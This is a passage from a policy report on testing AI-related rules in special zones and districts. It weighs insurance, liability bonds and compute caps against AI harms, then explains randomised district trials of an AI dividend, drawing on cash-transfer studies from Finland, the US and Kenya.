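Próspera makes firms carry liability insurance, but some AI risks are hard to insure. The criteria in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) include whether losses occur at random, whether an insurer can assess their probability and severity, and whether the largest possible loss is limited. Driverless-car crashes meet these criteria fairly well, because there are enough of them to estimate the risk and a single crash rarely threatens an insurer. The theft of a very capable model does not meet them, because nobody has reliable figures on how likely it is or how much damage could follow. One flaw in a popular model could also cause thousands of claims in the same week, far more than that year's premiums would cover.

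Insurers appear to be preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to build a stronger insurance market. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned in the prospectus for its share sale that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. A start-up in a zone is unlikely to get better cover than Anthropic, one of the largest developers.

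Insurance can also prevent harm if insurers inspect their customers and either refuse careless ones or charge them more. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that this could work particularly well for catastrophic risks, because a developer that can't afford to pay for a disaster has too little reason to avoid one. He proposes requiring developers to insure against such risks through a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together, and barring them from using their own subsidiaries as insurers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. His plan would need several major developers to join, so a national government could attempt it more easily than a single zone.

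A liability bond is money that a firm deposits before it starts a trial, from which victims can claim. The firm gets back whatever is left after an agreed period. A bond would make it harder for firms to shield their assets from claims, as shipping groups commonly do. Vuillemey found that nearly 90 per cent of the registered owners of large ships are companies with just one ship, which protects the rest of the group's assets if that ship causes an oil spill. An AI developer could similarly put its riskiest project in a subsidiary with almost no assets, but victims could still claim from the bond.

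Bonds suit small risks better than disasters. Suppose the developer in the theft example has US$50 million to lose. The security measures would reduce the world's expected damage by US$5 million a year but the developer's expected loss by only US$25,000 (US$50 million × 1/2,000), so it has no financial reason to spend US$2 million on them. The measures would pay for themselves only if the developer had at least US$4 billion at stake. Few companies could deposit that much, and a bond of that size would still leave US$6 billion of the damage uncovered.

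A host government could try to prevent harm, rather than pay for it afterwards, by capping how much computing power any developer uses in the zone. The cap would prevent training of the most capable models but still allow most everyday uses of AI. Data centres are large and hard to hide, so officials could enforce the cap reasonably well at first. But Caputo (2025) warns in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules based on the scale of a model's initial training may become less effective as developers find other ways to improve models. A firm could also bring in a model trained elsewhere, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

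| Harm | Insurance | Liability bond | Limit on computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless-car crash | Can cover most claims | Can cover a small fleet | Little use |
| Wrong diagnosis in a local clinic | Can cover most claims, up to a cap | Can cover a small trial | Little use |
| Faulty service sold abroad | Can cover claims if the policy includes foreign customers | Can cover some claims if foreigners may make them | Little use |
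| Cyberattack | Can cover limited attacks | Can cover a small part | Prevents some, if it keeps the most capable models out |
| Theft of a very capable model | Unlikely to cover the worst damage | Can cover a small part | Prevents it only if the model never enters the zone |
| Jobs lost in another region | Does not apply | Does not apply | Little use |

Insurance and bonds would not help the bookkeepers in another region, because losing work to a cheaper competitor normally doesn't give anyone a legal claim. If they live in the host country, its government could tax the zone's firms and spend the money on benefits or retraining. If they live abroad, their government would have to pay for this help, although it had no say in the trial and receives none of the zone's tax revenue.

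## How could a zone produce results that hold elsewhere?

Several small trials that each change one rule would avoid many of the errors that a single large zone produces. Suppose a government wants to know whether people would work less if they received an AI dividend, a monthly payment to every adult funded by a tax on AI companies. It could pay the dividend in 10 ordinary districts and compare them with 10 others that keep their existing rules. Each district that received the dividend would in effect be a zone with a typical population and one unusual rule.

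### Choosing the districts

The government invites every district to apply and promises to cover the cost of taking part. It rejects applicants that are much richer, poorer or smaller than average, and sorts 20 of the rest into pairs with similar incomes and employment. The government then tosses a coin to decide which district in each pair gets the dividend. These steps would prevent most of the bias towards rich places that Wang and Yang found in China. Because of the pairing, the more prosperous districts are also unlikely to all end up in the same group.

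A minister who starts the dividend where it looks most promising may wrongly expect the same benefits everywhere. In Gechter and colleagues' analysis of mobile money in South Asia, that mistake could leave a government worse off than running no new trial. The most informative sites were fairly typical ones, whose results were relevant to many other places. Picking a single site by lottery led to decisions hardly better than those made without a new trial.

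A lottery among volunteers also can't show what would happen in districts that never applied, because officials who apply may already like the idea and run it unusually well. The government can offer enough money to attract reluctant districts, or it can make participation compulsory, as Finland did when it tested a basic income in 2017 and 2018. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) reports that parliament passed a special law and the benefits agency drew 2,000 people by lot from about 175,000 on the minimum unemployment benefit.

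### What 10,000 answers are worth

Suppose the government surveys 500 people in each of the 20 districts. People in the same district tend to resemble one another because they share employers, rents and local officials. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if neighbours are no more alike than strangers and 1 if everyone in a district gives the same answer. The design effect is the factor by which this resemblance reduces the information in a survey. With a correlation of 0.05,

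design effect = 1 + (500 − 1) × 0.05 = 25.95

The 10,000 responses therefore carry about as much information as 385 independent ones (10,000 ÷ 25.95). If roughly 60 per cent of adults have jobs, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups of districts is about 10 percentage points. The trial would probably miss a 4-point fall in employment, though a fall of that size would be serious for a whole country.

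Extra interviews in the same districts add little. If the government surveyed 1,000 people in each district, the 20,000 responses would be worth about 393 independent ones, and no number of interviews could raise that above 400. Spreading the original 10,000 interviews over 40 districts would nearly double their value, to about 743 independent responses. The government could also use past employment records to adjust for lasting differences between districts. If this cut the correlation to 0.01, the margin of error with 20 districts would fall to just under 5 points. Using 40 districts as well would reduce it to about 3.6 points, so a 4-point fall might just be detectable.

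### Why one large zone is not enough

By the same formula, responses from a single district carry no more information than 20 independent ones (1 ÷ 0.05), even if a million people live there. Officials can measure employment in a large zone very precisely, but the gap between that one zone and the rest of the country still combines the effect of the dividend with everything else peculiar to the zone. If a car factory opens there in the same year, surveying more residents won't separate the jobs the factory creates from the jobs people give up because of the dividend.

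Economists often try to improve the comparison by using a synthetic comparison group, a weighted average of other places, with the weights chosen so that the average resembles the zone before the policy began. Suppose 64 per cent of adults in the zone had jobs, compared with 60 per cent in Ashby and 70 per cent in Bexford, two invented districts. A mixture of 60 per cent Ashby and 40 per cent Bexford matches the zone. Two years later, employment is 59 per cent in Ashby and 67 per cent in Bexford, so the mixture gives 62.2 per cent. If employment in the zone has fallen to 61 per cent, the estimated effect of the dividend is a loss of 1.2 points. Comparing the zone's change with Ashby's alone would suggest a loss of 2 points, and with Bexford's alone no loss at all.

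A synthetic control, which is a weighted mixture of comparison places, should track the zone on more than one measure for years before the policy. Abadie (2021) warns in *Using Synthetic Controls* that applying the method without regard to the setting and the data can produce misleading estimates.

A synthetic group can help when no single district is a good comparison, but it can't remove the effect of a car factory that only the zone has. It also fails if nowhere resembles the zone. No mixture of ordinary Chinese cities in 1980 would have reproduced a border town next to Hong Kong. If firms move from Ashby to the zone, Ashby's losses will distort the comparison. Even a perfect estimate would apply only to that zone, with its particular residents and officials.

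The method can do more good before a trial begins. Abadie and Zhao (2021), in *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design*, consider a ride-sharing company that can try a new pay plan in only one or a few cities. A lottery would be unbiased on average over many draws, but the company gets only one draw and might pick a city unlike the others. Abadie and Zhao instead choose the places that make this sum as small as possible:

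(national average − average of trial places)² + (national average − average of comparison places)²

The averages can include anything that predicts the outcome, such as income or past employment, and places can have different weights. A government with 20 or 40 districts can pair them and toss coins, but one that can afford only two or three trial sites would probably do better with this method. The government should publish the formula and the data before calculating the result, so nobody can adjust them to favour a particular place.

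### Residents, leavers and neighbours

Only adults who lived in the 10 trial districts before the announcement should receive the dividend, since otherwise people would move in to claim it. The government therefore needs a list of residents that predates the announcement. Finland's benefits agency used its records for November 2016, held the lottery on 15 December and sent letters to the winners on 28 December, so nobody could influence which group they were in.

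*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes an even more careful study, which researchers at OpenResearch ran with low-income adults in Illinois and Texas. Most of the participants had answered a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month. All 3,000 enrolled and began receiving US$50 a month before a lottery gave 1,000 of them US$1,000 a month instead, so nobody knew which payment they would get when they decided whether to enrol. Enrolment took a year, and the researchers expected that many of the people who would lose interest would drop out before the lottery, when their leaving could not make the two groups different.

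The researchers then have to follow everyone on the list, including those who move away. Otherwise, if people without jobs left because the dividend had pushed up rents, the employment rate would rise although nobody had found work. OpenResearch sent participants monthly surveys, which helped keep their addresses up to date, and 96 per cent answered the last main survey. Few American trials keep nearly as many participants. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reviewed 122 cash pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. An average of 37 per cent of participants dropped out of the data in the 26 randomised trials for which this could be calculated.

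A trial of a liability rule would need a similar list of firms. A new charter city has no residents to list, but if more people apply than it can house, it could choose among them by lottery. Researchers could then compare the winners with the losers, wherever they end up living. This comparison would measure how the city affects people who want to live there, but not how its rules would affect anyone else.

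Researchers also need data on people outside the trial. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied 653 villages in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about US$1,000 to each of some 10,500 poor households. One lottery chose 33 groups of villages in which two-thirds of the villages would receive money and 35 groups in which one-third would. A second lottery picked the villages in each group. The researchers could therefore compare similar households and shops that had more or less money arriving nearby.

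Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 per cent more than they would have if no one had been paid. Recipients' spending had risen by a similar proportion, so comparing only the two groups would have suggested that the cash had little lasting effect. The money had passed through local businesses, which sold more and paid more in wages. Prices rose by 0.1 per cent on average. One of the researchers co-founded GiveDirectly, but the lotteries left the researchers little room to arrange a flattering comparison.

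The AI dividend trial could use this method by paying residents of two-thirds of the neighbourhoods in some districts and one-third of them in others. The government should keep the comparison districts well away from the paid ones and survey the places in between.

### What the cash trials found

| | Finland | OpenResearch | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 2,000 unemployed people | 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 | About 10,500 poor households |
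| Comparison group | About 173,000 others on the same benefits | 2,000 people paid US$50 a month | Households in villages that received no money |
| Payment | €560 a month for two years, replacing benefits | US$1,000 a month for three years | About US$1,000 in total |
| Effect on work | 1.5 more days in the first year, possibly by chance | 3.9 points fewer in the labour market | No meaningful change among recipients |
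| Effect on neighbours | Not measured | Not measured | Spending up 13 per cent |

Finland's basic income left people who had no job about as well off as before, but let them keep the whole payment if they found work. At a wage of €2,000 a month, the share of pay that a newly employed person lost to taxes and reduced benefits fell from 66 to 43 per cent. People in the comparison group worked an average of 49 days in the first year. The effect on recipients could have been anything from about two fewer days of work to five more.

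In the second year recipients worked 6.6 days more than the comparison group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But in January 2018 the government began cutting benefits for unemployed people who did too little work or training, which put more pressure on the comparison group. Verho and colleagues therefore treat the second-year result as the combined effect of two policies. A trial needs protection from other reforms as well as from movement across its borders.

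Researchers should choose their main outcome before the trial starts. If they check 20 unrelated outcomes and the policy affects none of them, there is still a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The Finnish researchers had chosen days in employment as their main outcome in advance. They had planned to combine the two years, and they explained why they reported them separately. Without a plan, a government eager for good news could have announced only the second year's results.

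OpenResearch found a clearer reduction in work. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and so did their partners. Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about US$1,800 a year lower than the comparison group's. They spent most of the extra time on leisure, which some people would regard as a benefit, but their jobs got no better. The effect on work was moderate, and the 20-district trial in its basic form would probably not have detected a reduction of this size.

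Other American pilots give conflicting results. Corinth and Mayhew found that cash payments raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 percentage points across the 30 randomised trials with employment figures, but lowered it by an average of 3.2 points in the four largest. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from a group that campaigns for such payments, reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 per cent of the programmes it examined. Counting programmes gives a trial with 100 recipients as much weight as one with 3,000, and the memo mixes randomised trials with weaker evidence. The large trials deserve more weight, although the biggest, in Los Angeles, lost 55 per cent of its original sample.

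### Why these trials do not reproduce an AI economy

Finland, OpenResearch and GiveDirectly all paid people in economies that still needed human labour. Because jobs were available, OpenResearch could measure whether people chose to work less, and 58 per cent of participants had a job at the start. If AI had replaced much of that work, a dividend might hardly change employment, and a government would want to know whether people could live on the dividend and what they did with their time. Corinth and Mayhew also doubt that the American results would apply to a labour market that AI had transformed.

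Recipients in the American and Finnish trials were also too thinly spread to change wages, rents or attitudes to work. OpenResearch's 1,000 recipients lived in 19 counties that included Chicago and Dallas. The Kenyan trial reached whole villages, but its money came from donors outside the area. Each dollar raised local economic activity by an estimated US$2.50, partly because nobody nearby had to pay for it. A national dividend would have to take the money from somebody, who would then have less to spend or invest.

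The AI dividend trial would have the same weakness if the national government paid for it. Taxing AI companies in the trial districts would be worse, since the companies could move to a neighboring district and the payment would shrink, as in the earlier example. A government could reasonably test the payment with national funds and study the tax separately, as long as it didn't present the trial as a test of both.

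The government could bring the test closer to an AI economy by including some districts where automation has already closed a large employer. These districts would be less typical of the present, so the government should report their results separately. Even there, residents could commute or move to places that still had jobs, which they couldn't do if AI displaced workers throughout the country.

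### Affordable payments and a fixed end

The trial should pay no more than the government could afford nationally. If the tax would raise enough for US$100 a month, a trial that paid US$500 would test a policy the government couldn't fund. OpenResearch's payment of US$1,000 a month raised household income by about 40 per cent, but paying that to every American adult would cost over US$3 trillion a year. The trial should also use no more staff than the government could provide nationally, because results from a district with ten specially trained advisers would reflect the advisers' work as well as the dividend.

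Generous terms can make a trial's results harder to apply elsewhere, but this matters less when the trial finds little effect. Finland's basic income trial improved the incentive to work by more than any realistic national policy could, according to VATT Institute for Economic Research's *The Finnish Basic Income experiment failed to produce any sizable short-term employment* (2021). A less generous version would probably have had even less effect on similar people. A large effect would have been much harder to interpret, because it might have depended on the generous terms.

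A fixed end date lets the government stop without the kind of dispute that Honduras has with Próspera, but it also affects how people behave. Someone who would leave a job for a lifelong income may stay in it if the payments last only three years. To test for this, the government could promise two years of payments in half of the trial districts and ten in the other half, then compare how people behave. This would halve the number of districts behind each estimate, and a later government would have to honour the ten-year promise.

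Publishing failures has to be required from the start, because people tend to lose enthusiasm for a report when the results are poor. Seventy of the 122 American pilots had published no report on what happened to recipients, although some were still running. The government could hire independent researchers under a contract that requires them to publish on a set date, whatever they find.

### Why districts wait for each other

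When one district pays for a policy trial, every other district can use the results for free. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) models this situation. In a simple version of the model, two identical districts can each run a trial that costs US$4 million. Each trial has a 50 per cent chance of finding a policy worth US$10 million to any district that adopts it. A district on its own would run the trial, because the expected gain of US$5 million exceeds the US$4 million cost.

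If the neighbour is already running a trial, a second one helps only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The chance of that is 25 per cent, so the district paying for the second trial has an expected gain of US$2.5 million. That is less than the US$4 million cost, so the district waits. But the neighbour would also have an expected gain of US$2.5 million, because it could copy the successful policy. Their combined gain of US$5 million exceeds the cost, so the second trial should go ahead.

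Districts may also test the wrong policies. In the model, a district can push its neighbour to run its own trial by testing a policy the neighbour would not want to copy. When the districts' preferences differ moderately, both choose policies further apart than they would like, and each learns less from the other. This is a theoretical prediction from a working paper, Callander and Harstad (2013), which does not allow for people moving between districts. But it is a reason to doubt that a country with many independent zones would produce the most useful experiments.

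Callander and Harstad propose that a national government later impose one of the tested policies on everyone. Districts then compete to have theirs chosen, which can encourage them to run trials and to test policies that others could accept. Callander calls this a "clumsy central government", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015). One drawback of the clumsiness is that a district may have to give up a policy that worked well there. China's experience suggests another, since officials who expect a reward for a successful trial put in effort that disappears when the policy is rolled out. A national government could avoid this by choosing the policy itself and paying for the trials whatever their results, as in the AI dividend example.

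### Can a trial keep up with AI?

OpenResearch began enrolling people in October 2019, made its last payments in October 2023 and published its results on employment in July 2024. ChatGPT appeared about two years after the US$1,000 payments began. Critics can fairly object that if a trial of a particular AI product took this long, nobody would still be using the product when the results came out.

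The objection is weaker for a dividend, because people's response to an extra US$100 a month probably changes more slowly than software does. A rule about software can also outlast any one version. For example, a government could let any program renew prescriptions if its error rate stayed below a set limit in monthly checks. Companies could update their models during the trial, and the results would show how well the rule worked as the software changed.

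Governments can speed up some of the work too. Finland measured employment from official registers, which is quicker than interviewing everyone. A government could keep the same 20 districts ready, with their past records already compiled, and hold a new lottery whenever it wanted to test another rule. It could publish interim results every six months, provided it set the dates in advance and required stronger evidence at each one, because repeated checks produce more false alarms.

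Shorter trials would miss effects that take time to appear or fade. People who received OpenResearch's payments reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second. Their loss of earnings grew during the study. A report after one year would have made the payments look better on both measures.

If a decision can't wait, the government can adopt the rule nationally but introduce it district by district in random order, much as GiveDirectly randomized the order in which it paid Kenyan villages. Suppose 10 districts adopt the rule each month until all 200 have it. Researchers would have more than a year to compare early districts with late ones, and no district would wait more than 20 months. They could learn whether an AI service was causing frequent accidents, but probably not how it would affect wages, because every district would have the rule before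 most employers had adjusted.
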